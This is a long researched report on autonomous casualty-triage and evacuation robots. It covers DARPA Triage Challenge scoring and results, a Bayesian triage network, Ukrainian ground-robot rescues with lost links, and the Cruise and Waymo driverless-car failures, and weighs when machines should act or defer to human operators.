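The DARPA Triage Challenge was a three-year competition between teams building machines that assess casualties. DARPA's *Systems Competition Rules* (2026) place the robots in the first few minutes of an incident with too many casualties for medics to assess in time. Drones and ground robots examine people from a distance and direct the medics to the most urgent cases. DARPA calls this decision support, so the medics remain in charge. Actors and manikins with simulated injuries serve as the casualties, and the teams know only the general setting beforehand, such as a battlefield or a building collapsed by an earthquake.

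The first round, in autumn 2024, used a battlefield, an ambushed convoy and a plane crash. For the second, a year later in Perry, Georgia, DARPA staged the crash of a C-130 transport plane and a night ambush. The robots had to operate with full autonomy. Some casualties walked around, and others could be lying under a thin layer of rubble. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page for the 2025 round gives the main points for each report on a casualty:

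| What the robot reports | Correct | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Severe bleeding, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Trouble breathing, present or absent | +4 | −2 |
| Alertness (eyes, speech and movement, scored separately) | +2 each | −2 each |
| Wounds (head, torso, arms and legs, scored separately) | +1 each | −1 each |
| Heart rate, within 5 beats per minute | +1 | 0 |
| Breathing rate, within 3 breaths per minute | +1 | 0 |

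A correct location earned five more points, and there were bonuses for speed.

Under these rules, a coin toss on severe bleeding earns an average of 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 2 = 1 point. If a blank earns nothing, guessing scores better on average than reporting that the robot can't tell. A missed bleed also loses the same two points as a false alarm, whereas the performance goals for defibrillators set different limits for the two errors. A robot medic tuned to win this competition would need retuning before anyone relied on it alone, because missing the bleeding in the Marine's thigh is much worse than stopping for a man who turns out to be fine.

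DART, a team from the nonprofit research organisation Battelle, came first in 2025 with 728 points, ahead of the University of Maryland's RoboScout with 630. Teams' scores varied widely between the two courses. DART scored 536 on one and 192 on the other, while a team called UAS-DTU scored 109 and 278. A robot's performance at one kind of scene does not seem to reliably predict its performance at another.

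### The final in November 2026

The final took place from November 5 to 13 at Disaster City, a training site in College Station, Texas. DARPA's *Systems Competition* page describes four tests of separate skills, called gates. One gave the robots 15 minutes to find as many casualties as they could, and another gave them five minutes to pick out the severely injured from people whose positions they already knew. A third tested whether they could identify injuries, judge alertness and rank people for evacuation. An optional fourth tested whether they could measure heart and breathing rates.

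The best teams went on to work with human medics. The robots started five minutes before the medics, who looked at the information the robots had sent before following them, according to a programme summary from DARPA (2026). Half the score depended on how quickly and accurately the robots found and sorted casualties. Another 20% depended on how many of the severely injured the medics treated before they "died", and the remaining 30% on decisions about evacuation.

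RoboScout won the $1.5 million grand prize and DART came second, according to *UMD's Team RoboScout Wins $1.5M DARPA Triage…* (Herschbach, 2026), published on the university's own news site. RoboScout also won the award for vital signs. UA.News reports that RoboScout and its medics found every casualty in two 25-minute scenarios, one set after a tornado and the other during a night-time attack on a military base. In the baseline, medics working without robots found about half.

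That is a strong result for finding people. But the trial compared medics who had robots with medics who didn't, so it doesn't show that a robot judges an injury as well as a medic.

The team also identified three casualties who had seemed stable but were getting worse from internal bleeding. Their injuries were the closest to the Marine's in any of these trials. UA.News credits the whole team, which included two medics, so a robot alone might not have caught all three.

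RoboScout's operators steered the machines by hand for almost 40% of each run. Teams earned a 15-point bonus if their machines ran autonomously at least 60% of the time, so RoboScout used nearly all the manual control it could without losing the bonus. That share may reflect the scoring more than how much help the robots needed. Still, RoboScout won with operators available to take control, and a robot medic out of contact would have none.

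### How one team combines weak evidence

Team Chiron, which included researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, published its method in unusual detail. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Bayesian Network for Robust Assessment of Casualties in Autonomous Triage*, presented the system and its results from the 2024 round. Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage*, gave a fuller account of the robots, using the same results. The method has five steps:

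1. Drones search the area for casualties and visible bleeding, and four-legged robots go closer, where they can hold a camera steady.
2. Separate programs each judge one sign, such as whether the eyes are open or whether there is severe bleeding.
3. Matching software groups the readings that belong to the same person.
4. A Bayesian network combines the readings and estimates any signs that the sensors missed.
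5. The system reports its assessment of the casualty and updates it when new readings arrive.

A Bayesian network is a diagram that shows which conditions make others more likely, with a probability attached to each link. Teams normally learn these probabilities from data, but no suitable data on mass casualties existed, so Chiron's engineers interviewed three experts in emergency medicine and turned their statements into numbers. For example, "almost always" became a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, and a moderate association became one between 0.4 and 0.6. The experts then reviewed the draft and challenged its assumptions.

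One of the network's probabilities is 0.7, the chance that someone with a head wound has closed eyes. To see how an update works, suppose that 30% of casualties have head wounds and that 20% of the others have closed eyes (both figures are invented). If a robot sees closed eyes, the probability of a head wound is

(0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.35 = 0.6.

The reading has doubled the probability of a head wound from 30% to 60%. The network can also use this result to estimate signs the robot can't measure. Suppose the microphone has failed. If abnormal speech affects half the people with head wounds and a fifth of those without, the probability that this casualty's speech is abnormal rises from 29% to 38% (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.2).

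The calculation assumes that the eyes are in fact closed. Chiron's network also treated its detectors' readings as certain, partly because the detectors came from separate groups and gave no measure of confidence. If the eye detector is right only 80% of the time, the probability of a head wound in this example should be about 45% instead of 60%. Rusiecki and colleagues plan to add confidence scores.

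### What the network improved

The results cover 20 casualties and nine signs for each, or 180 items in all.

| | Sensors alone | With the network |
|---|---|---|
| Items the system reported | 55 (31%) | 171 (95%) |
| Items it got right, out of all 180 | 25 (14%) | 96 (53%) |
| Share of reported items that were right | 46% | 56% |
| Severe bleeding | 6 right out of 12 | 12 right out of 19 |
| Trouble breathing | 5 right out of 6 | 16 right out of 19 |

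Most of the improvement came from answering more often. The system missed one of the 20 casualties but gave a full report on each of the other 19. Wrong answers lost no points in 2024, so filling in a blank could only help the score.

With the 2025 penalties applied to the 2024 counts, and without bonuses or points for location, the sensors alone score 18 points and the network scores 84, so the network's extra answers were worth having overall. But only 23 of its 57 answers about alertness (eyes, speech and movement) were right. Those answers would have lost the network 22 points, compared with six for the sensors alone, so it should have left more of them blank.

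The most important result for a robot medic is the one for bleeding, and 12 out of 19 correct is not much better than a coin toss. Rusiecki and colleagues don't say how many of the seven errors were missed bleeds, which could leave people untreated, and how many were false alarms. They also excluded a third run because the hardware failed before the robots set off. That is fair in a test of a reasoning method, but a Marine on the roadside would also depend on the hardware working.

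These are early numbers from a team that placed fourth of 11 in 2024 and sixth of nine in 2025, so better systems probably exist. The network takes up less than 100 megabytes and updates in under a millisecond, so a robot can carry it and use it when out of contact. Rusiecki and colleagues nevertheless want a human in the loop and describe the system as a tool to aid experts, not replace them.

### ATRACT

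A British project has built a system in which a medic always makes the final decision. The system, described in *ATRACT* (Ahmad, Pina and colleagues, 2026), combines drone video with readings from a chest strap that records heart rate, breathing rate, posture and movement. It then classifies soldiers' injuries as low, mild or severe.

The test conditions were very different from those on a battlefield. Healthy cadets wore the straps and acted out six scripted actions: an arm injury, a head injury, limping, collapsing while walking, crawling and running. The best versions of the system identified 85.7% of the actions correctly. They recognised limping, collapsing, crawling and running without error, but had trouble with the head and arm injuries. One version misidentified the arm injury as a collapse, and another misidentified the head injury as an arm injury.

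The test was probably smaller than the percentage suggests. Nearly every accuracy figure in the paper is a multiple of one seventh (85.7% is six sevenths and 71.4% is five sevenths), so the researchers may have tested the system on as few as seven clips. If so, the improvement from 71.4% with video alone to 85.7% with both sources amounts to one more clip assessed correctly.

The cadets were healthy, so Ahmad and colleagues altered their vital-sign readings to make them more realistic, using a model trained on records from more than 90 intensive-care patients. Cadets acting an arm injury got readings like those of a bleeding patient, and those acting a collapse got readings like those of a patient in cardiac arrest. The alteration therefore depended on the acted injury, and if the researchers altered the test recordings in the same way, they gave the system a clue to the right answer.

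Ahmad and colleagues accept that ATRACT is still limited for battlefield use. It also relies on a link to a base station, which analyses the data from the drone and straps. If that link fails, the medic gets no assessment.

### Actors, manikins and real patients

Researchers can't injure people to test a robot, so every trial has to use substitutes. An actor can groan, keep his eyes shut and wear convincing fake blood, but he can't produce the pulse of someone who has lost two litres of blood. DARPA took the true heart and breathing rates from sensors strapped to people's chests. This is a sound test of whether a robot can measure a pulse from a distance, but a system trained on these scenes might learn to associate heavy bleeding with a normal pulse.

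DARPA also barred self-funded teams from using human data in the challenge other than the data it provided. Jeremy Pamplin, the doctor who ran the programme, said after the final that the teams' models had been trained mainly in simulated conditions and still needed to be checked against data from real trauma patients, according to UA.News.

Unusual cases are a further problem. One of RoboScout's engineers said in the University of Maryland's *Robot-Assisted Triage* that humans are good at recognising them, but that a robot will miss anything its training data didn't include. Field trials may not reveal what a robot would miss, because a staged disaster includes only the injuries its organisers thought of.

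*Accelerating Lifesaving Tech Through the Army's Innovation Engine* (Hepburn) describes a mass-casualty exercise in Poland in May 2026, where the US Army tested trauma sensors from six companies chosen from 198 submissions. Medics placed the sensors on casualties, and evaluators looked at whether the devices could detect internal bleeding and other conditions that are hard to spot early. Contact sensors may suit the Marine's injury better than a camera does, but a robot medic would need to attach them without hurting him.

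### Who does the treating?

Human medics gave all the treatment in the DARPA final. In *When a Catastrophe Is Too Big or Dangerous, Send in…* (2026), John Tucker of Maryland Today follows a medic through a staged highway pile-up at a rehearsal that summer. Robots had already spent ten minutes locating and assessing the victims. The medic was about to put a tourniquet on a manikin's severed arm when blood burst from the manikin's upper thigh, and he plugged the wound with a finger. RoboScout's robots could have reported that bleed but had no way to stop it.

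Robots that can treat such injuries are still a goal. DARPA's *Surgical* competition offers $3.5 million in prizes for robots that assist with trauma surgery and eventually perform it independently. Wachs (2026), in *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*, reports that surgeons, engineers and officials who met in Indianapolis in December 2025 expected progress to be gradual. The tasks they thought robots could do on their own fairly soon included suturing along a set path and placing needles. They thought controlling bleeding and adapting to surprises during an operation were much further off. They said surgery in the field was held back by a lack of good data on trauma care and of any agreed way to measure a machine's surgical competence. They also expected people to reject a robot after one visible failure, even if its overall record was better than a human's.

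These are opinions from half-hour group discussions, not test results, and traction is simpler than surgery. But no robot in these trials applied traction or even pressed on a wound. The instruction table for the robot medic was written for a robot that could at least press on a wound.

For places with no signal, the participants made the more modest suggestion that the robot could coach a human medic through a procedure step by step. A robot medic might similarly tell a conscious Marine where to press on an open wound, but this would not help with bleeding inside the thigh.

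### Leaving one casualty for another

RoboScout's robot dogs use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to question casualties and ask them to move. The answers help show how alert someone is. According to the team, a separate inference engine called Triage AI judges urgency, so a fluent conversation with a casualty is not evidence that a language model can rank patients.

During the rehearsal, one of the dogs examined a bloodied victim and told her, "I need to assess others. A medic will be here soon." It left an injured person so that it could continue its task, much as the robot medic might leave the Marine. This was acceptable because the dog's task was to assess casualties and a medic really was on the way, but a robot medic that had lost contact could not honestly promise that help was coming.

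The DARPA trials tested one kind of prioritization, since the robots had to judge which casualties needed evacuation first. But every casualty was part of the assigned task, so no robot had to decide whether an injury justified delaying other work, such as delivering medicine to a hospital. DARPA listed smoke, darkness, rubble and loud noises among the difficulties of the 2025 courses, but not loss of contact.

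A trial could include both by giving each robot a delivery with a deadline, placing casualties along the route and cutting the link at random. Before the runs, a panel of medics and commanders would decide what the robot should do in each case, knowing the true injuries and how urgently the hospital needed the cargo. Organisers would then compare the robot's choices with the panel's, and its assessment of each injury with the actual injury, to see whether its mistakes came from misjudging injuries or from having the wrong priorities. Where the panel was split, they could record what the robot did but would have no right answer to score it against.

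## Robots and driverless vehicles in use when the operator cannot help

Crews who run ground robots in Ukraine constantly worry about losing contact with them. The robots carry supplies to the front and sometimes bring back a wounded soldier, so they are the closest thing in use to a robot medic. Almost all of them are steered by a person, and when the link fails they usually cannot decide what to do on their own.

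### Steering from a basement

The operator sits some way behind the front and drives the robot using video from its camera. UNIAN's *The world's first unmanned combat mission*, which draws on Associated Press reporting, describes one soldier who works from a basement less than 10 kilometres from the fighting. He controls every movement, so he has to see the road and send commands the whole way.

New robots usually arrive with analogue radios, which Russian forces can jam. Adevărul's *Cursa contracrometru a Ucrainei pentru o armată robotică*, a Romanian summary of a Kyiv Post report, describes a workshop near the Donetsk front that replaces the radios with Starlink satellite terminals, mobile phone connections or encrypted digital radio. The conversion costs $750 to $1,000 per robot, not including the Starlink equipment and subscription. If the signal fails while a robot is carrying a wounded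 soldier, both are stranded in the open.

A jammer only affects robots within its range, so a robot that could back out by itself might regain contact. A satellite outage can cut off every robot on the network at once. Starlink failed worldwide on July 24, 2025, and Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's drone forces, said the service was down along the entire front for about two and a half hours. A crew that relied on Starlink for all its robots could not have sent a second one to help the first.

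Calling for help can also be dangerous. A medic told the Kyiv Independent that Russian troops listen to Ukrainian radio traffic and send drones as soon as they hear the word "evacuation" (*In Ukraine's drone-dominated battlefield, critically wounded face slim chance to survive*). A robot's arrival may also reveal a casualty's position. Dagens, a news site, retells a case in which a robot brought supplies to a wounded soldier hiding with two prisoners near Kostiantynivka. Russian forces noticed the movement and attacked with artillery and drones, killing one of the prisoners and damaging the robot's wheels.

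So staying beside the Marine and calling repeatedly could get him killed in a place like this, even though it seemed like a harmless way to wait. The risk depends on who else is watching and listening.

### How much evacuation robots do

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to Defence Ministry figures in the Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month*. The number rose every month. The ministry's monthly figures in Слово и дело's *ВСУ впервые провели более 30 тысяч миссий с помощью НРК* (2026) add up to 171,253 missions over the ten months. The total includes both logistics and evacuation, but the vast majority were simple supply runs.

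Robots carry out only 0.25–0.3% of medical evacuations, Colonel Ihor Plis, who runs the coordination of military medicine at Ukraine's Medical Forces Command, said in September 2026, according to Главком's *Яку частку медичних евакуацій на фронті забезпечують роботи?*. In the rest, people carry the wounded out on foot or drive them out in armoured vehicles, in cars, or on quad bikes and motorcycles.

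Multiplying the two figures would be a mistake because the 0.3% is a share of all medical evacuations, not of robot missions, and Plis did not give the total. In a hypothetical month with 10,000 evacuations, robots would have carried out no more than 30. If the army's total includes later journeys between medical posts, robots may carry out more than 0.3% of evacuations over the first and most dangerous stretch.

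Plis's description of the work explains some of the gap. Robots go out mainly at night or at dawn, and Russian drones often hit them before they reach the casualty. One unit lost five robots in a row on a single mission. On most models the patient lies in the open, and some patients have had to shoot at drones from the robot.

The patient also gets no treatment on the way. Artem Yatsenko, of the volunteer medical battalion Hospitallers, told Главком that a soldier with a tourniquet high on the groin could lose the whole leg if he spends hours on a robot. In an armoured ambulance, medics could loosen or move the tourniquet. Главком's *Евакуація поранених* reports that Serhii Tolkachov, deputy commander of the Medical Forces, so gives priority to crewed armoured ambulances when the risk is acceptable. Robots are for stretches where sending a crew would probably cause more casualties.

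### Who decided to fetch the wounded

A supply run by a ground robot from Ukraine's 25th Airborne Brigade closely resembles the robot medic's errand. The robot took supplies to soldiers at the front and picked up a seriously wounded man on the way back, according to Censor.NET's *25th Brigade ground robot evacuates seriously wounded Ukrainian soldier from battlefield*. The brigade's account doesn't establish who ordered the pickup or when. The crew may have planned it before departure, or someone may have redirected the robot after it delivered the supplies.

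Planned pickups seem more likely to be the general pattern. Plis says that robots often carry ammunition and water forward and collect a wounded soldier on the return leg, and that the soldier may wait several days for such a run. So humans usually know about the casualty and fit him into the supply schedule. This also removes most of the robot medic's dilemma, because the supply robot has already made its delivery when it picks him up, whereas the robot medic finds the Marine on the way out, with the medicine still on board.

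The rescue of Oleksandr, a soldier whose leg was shattered near Lyptsi in the Kharkiv region, is documented in much more detail. Censor.NET's *Evacuation of wounded using ground-based robotic complex* retells the story from the New York Times. A drone crew saw the explosion that wounded him and noticed that he was still moving. They told the command post, then used a drone with a loudspeaker to tell him to crawl towards its light. Two soldiers later found him and helped him to a dugout, where a medic splinted the leg.

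He then waited three days because a ground robot might get stuck after the recent rain. A commander approved the run and sent a Zmii-500 robot after dark, with other drones escorting it. Soldiers at the dugout helped Oleksandr aboard, and the pilots could talk to him by radio on the way back. Surgeons saw him almost 99 hours after the explosion, and his condition was stable.

A human made the decision before the robot left, knowing the wound, the weather and the route. The three-day wait was also a human decision. It may well have been right, since a robot stuck in a field could have left Oleksandr worse off than in the dugout, but it was not safe. He had an infection and had lost a lot of blood by the time he reached surgery.

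In another rescue, people changed the plan during the mission. A robot called Gimli was carrying a wounded soldier of the 58th Brigade when it sank into mud in an open field. The crew sent a second robot, Ardal, which pulled it out, and Gimli finished the journey. UA.News' *In the Kharkiv region, two ground robots helped evacuate a wounded soldier* lists an operator and a navigator working under a squad leader. The operation took more than six hours. Without a working link, Gimli could have tried to free itself, but it could not have called for Ardal.

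These robots also need the casualty to climb aboard or someone else to load him. The 128th Brigade trains recruits to load the wounded onto robots, according to Радіо Свобода's *Дрони рятують життя солдатів. Історії евакуації поранених з допомогою НРК*. In one of the brigade's rescues, a robot carried two men about three kilometres to the evacuation team after two attempts with a crewed vehicle had failed. The less badly hurt man had helped the other aboard. If a robot of this type found the Marine alone, he would have to climb on with a broken leg.

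Some wounded soldiers refuse to be evacuated by robot, according to a platoon commander quoted by UNIAN. Their refusal seems reasonable, since his unit can lose three or four robots in a week. A voice link lets the crew explain the risks and hear the soldier's answer. If the link fails, the robot needs to recognise a refusal by itself.

The rescue of a 77-year-old woman walking out of the contested area near Lyman in April 2026 may be the closest these operations come to a roadside encounter. Defense News reports that the robot caught up with her carrying a blanket on which an operator had painted "Grandma, get on!" She hadn't known it was coming, but the unit had, and it had a reconnaissance drone overhead, so the robot did not have to recognise by itself that she was a person who needed help.

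### Two wounded men and a dead link

On August 15, 2026, a Russian drone struck a robot carrying two wounded soldiers in the Kharkiv region. The strike knocked out the Starlink terminal, which cut the link to the operator and left the robot motionless, according to the Reuters report *How a Ukrainian commander sped through the 'kill zone'* (Hnidyi and Peleschuk, 2026). One man crawled into a ditch. The other remained strapped to the robot with a nearly severed foot.

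Vladyslav Polskyi, a company commander from another unit, was watching on a screen about 15 kilometres away. He later told LB.ua's *Вивезти пораненого з кілзони* (2026) that he had considered sending a second robot, but it would have taken too long over bad ground. The sun was coming up, and the alternative to going himself was to wait until evening. He drove out in an unarmoured pickup without a helmet or body armour.

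The company commander reached the two badly wounded soldiers in 15 to 20 minutes and left with them in under a minute, according to Главком's *«Шанси були мізерні». На Харківщині командир роти сам евакуював двох тяжкопоранених бійців*. Ihor Lutsenko, a serviceman and former member of parliament, puts the usual speed of a ground robot at no more than 7 to 10 kilometres an hour in *Государство обрекает украинского солдата в килл-зоне на медленную смерть в случае ранения*. At that speed, 15 kilometres takes between an hour and a half and just over two hours.

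A robot able to drive itself might have saved them by continuing to the medics if the strike disabled only the Starlink terminal. But Главком describes the robot as destroyed, in which case no software could have moved it.

A fallback of finishing the route would also have caused a problem, because the robot would have driven off with one man strapped on and left the other in a ditch. That could be the best available choice, since the man on board was badly hurt and somebody might still fetch the other. But it is a choice about whom to help, and a navigation system would make it without detecting it.

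The commanders could still see the men after losing control of the robot, because a surveillance drone was filming them. Designers might use such a drone to pass orders by short-range radio to a robot below that has lost its satellite link, much as the crew near Lyptsi used a loudspeaker to reach Oleksandr.

A robot that stops can also endanger the people who have to recover it. Ukrainian troops sometimes go into dangerous areas to retrieve disabled robots, according to Dagens. A robot medic that stops whenever it loses contact might therefore expose soldiers to the danger the army bought it to avoid.

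### Nearly 20 kilometres, most of it without a driver

In late 2026 Ukraine's Lava regiment sent a supply robot controlled by AI software along a route of about 20 kilometres. UA.News' *Ukraine Conducts First Combat Mission Using an AI-Powered Ground Robot* reports that it travelled nearly 20 kilometres "without operator intervention". But according to the regiment's own account, in Censor.NET's *93% of route without operator*, the robot drove 93% of the route alone and an operator took over for 1.4 kilometres.

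The regiment hasn't explained why the operator stepped in for 7% of the route. If the software couldn't cope with that stretch, losing contact there would have left the robot stuck, however well it drove the other 18.6 kilometres. If the operator was only being careful, the robot might have got through on its own.

Before the run, another ground vehicle scanned the route with a laser to build a 3D model. The main robot followed the model while its cameras identified the road, its edges and any obstacles. The operator could change the route and set the speed for each section.

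The run tested only driving. It did not test whether the robot could tell a wounded soldier from any other obstacle, or whether it could decide if helping him justified a late delivery. The regiment names evacuation as a possible next step. A planned pickup would require fairly little beyond what the robot already does, because a human has already decided whom to collect and the robot only has to get there and back.

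Andrii Kopach, who commands the regiment's ground robot battalion, said the operator "stops being a driver and becomes a dispatcher". He wants one dispatcher to manage several robots. That moves the human from in the loop to on the loop for driving and makes each robot less dependent on a continuous link, but several robots may need the same person at once. Driverless taxi companies already work roughly this way, and two of their failures in San Francisco show what can go wrong.

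### A pull-over with a woman under the car

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a street in San Francisco. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. It then started moving again to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet (six metres) at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with severe injuries.

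Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact, and it was programmed to get out of traffic after that kind of collision. Exponent found that the woman's lower legs were still in view of one of the car's cameras, but the software was no longer tracking her as a person. The car stopped because it detected a problem with a wheel's movement, not because it had recognised that somebody was trapped.

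Pulling over is sensible if another car has scraped the door, because a car that stops in its lane blocks traffic and may cause a second crash. Here, the car applied its designers' rule to the wrong situation.

The car could still communicate with Cruise, but its software didn't wait for anyone to look at the scene before moving. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised there had been some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking. Deferring to a human before moving again would have been better, because leaving her pinned for another minute would have done far less harm than dragging her.

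In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to update their software so that the cars would stay where they were after certain collisions. By then California had suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, partly because regulators said the company had withheld information about the dragging, and Cruise had stopped its driverless service across the United States. Its chief executive resigned the same month. A year later the company admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators and agreed to pay a $500,000 penalty. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

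A robot medic could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose it is pulling on the Marine's leg when it loses contact with its operator, and its fallback is to return to base. If its software no longer registers that it is attached to a person, it will set off and drag the leg with it. Before any fallback that requires it to move, the robot should check whether someone is touching it, underneath it or depending on what it is doing. If it can't tell, it should usually stay put.

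### Seven thousand dark traffic lights

On December 20, 2025, a power failure affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

The cars are instructed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask a human to confirm that they have made the safest choice. Waymo's statement *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the company's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, but that requests for confirmation rose sharply and created a backlog. Some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

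Waymo said its staff were receiving the requests but couldn't answer them fast enough. A hypothetical example shows how quickly that can happen. Suppose ten people each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal evening, 15 requests arrive each minute and waits are short. A power cut then doubles that to 30, so the backlog grows by ten a minute and reaches 300 after half an hour. A car that sends a request then waits 15 minutes. Even if power returns and requests fall to 15 a minute, the staff reduce the backlog by only five a minute and need another hour to clear it.

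For the car, this queue amounts to lost contact, even though its radio works. A robot medic that starts its fallback only when the signal disappears would wait in a queue like this for as long as it lasted, while the Marine bled. The fallback should start whenever an answer doesn't arrive in time, whatever the reason. With a queue, unlike with silence, the system can estimate how long the wait will be. If the doctor won't be free for 15 minutes and the robot's limit is three, the robot can act at once instead of waiting the three minutes first.

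Waymo directed its cars to pull over and park so it could return them to their depots in waves, the trade publication Smart Cities Dive reported. It then announced a fleet-wide software update that would let cars cross dark intersections "more decisively", and promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders.

The update makes sense for dark traffic lights. All the cars were requesting help with the same event, so people at Waymo could settle much of the question once, during the emergency, and send the answer to every car as an advance instruction. A shared update would work less well for a group of robot medics in a mass-casualty incident, because each would need help with a different patient. Doctors would need to triage the robots' requests, answering one about internal bleeding before one about a stable fracture.

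Making cars more decisive also removes some human checks. The Cruise car acted without asking when it should have waited, while many of the Waymo cars that asked and waited would probably have done better to proceed. Making a machine ask more often makes the first mistake less likely but the second more likely, so designers still have to work out which decisions can safely wait.

Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake could be much worse than a power cut because phone networks might fail along with the traffic lights, and there could be injured people in the road. Cars would need help from remote operators more often, when those operators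 would be harder to reach.

### What footage and company figures leave out

Ukraine's mission counts include only successful missions, so they leave out robots that set out and never arrived. According to the Kyiv Independent, a unit earns points for each successful mission it logs in Delta, the army's battlefield information system, and spends them on equipment. The ministry verifies the entries, which makes it harder for units to invent missions.

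The rescue figures have the same gap. The special operations unit Artan reported that its robots rescued 45 soldiers and travelled 4,258 kilometres in the summer of 2026. LondonLovesBusiness' *The machines taking the bullets* notes that the unit did not disclose how many vehicles it used or how many journeys they made. A commander choosing between a robot and a stretcher party would want to know how often rescue attempts failed. If the robots carried one soldier at a time, 45 rescues in 50 attempts would make them fairly dependable, but 45 in 200 would mean that most attempts failed.

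Lutsenko writes that robots often fail to reach the wounded, and that Russian drones sometimes hit the robots while they are carrying a patient. He considers most of the robots suitable only for recovering the dead. He is campaigning for armoured vehicles and gives no counts, so his account is a reason to treat the official figures with caution but can't replace them.

Public attention can also mislead. Polskyi received Ukraine's highest military honour nine days after his rescue. According to LB.ua, Alina Mykhailova, who leads another unit's medical service, criticised it as an award for the number of likes. She said many crews drive unarmoured cars into similar danger without a video of it spreading online.

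Companies also choose what to publish. Waymo's figure of 7,000 signals counts successful crossings. To judge the backlog, an outsider would need to know how many requests the cars sent, how long each request waited and how many cars blocked a road while waiting. In its first public statement, Cruise described how its car had braked for the woman but left out that the car had then dragged her.

Losing contact makes the selection worse because a robot that loses its link stops sending pictures, and if nobody recovers it, its own record is lost too. The August stranding became famous because a separate drone was filming from above. If the only camera had been on the robot, the footage would have ended with the strike.
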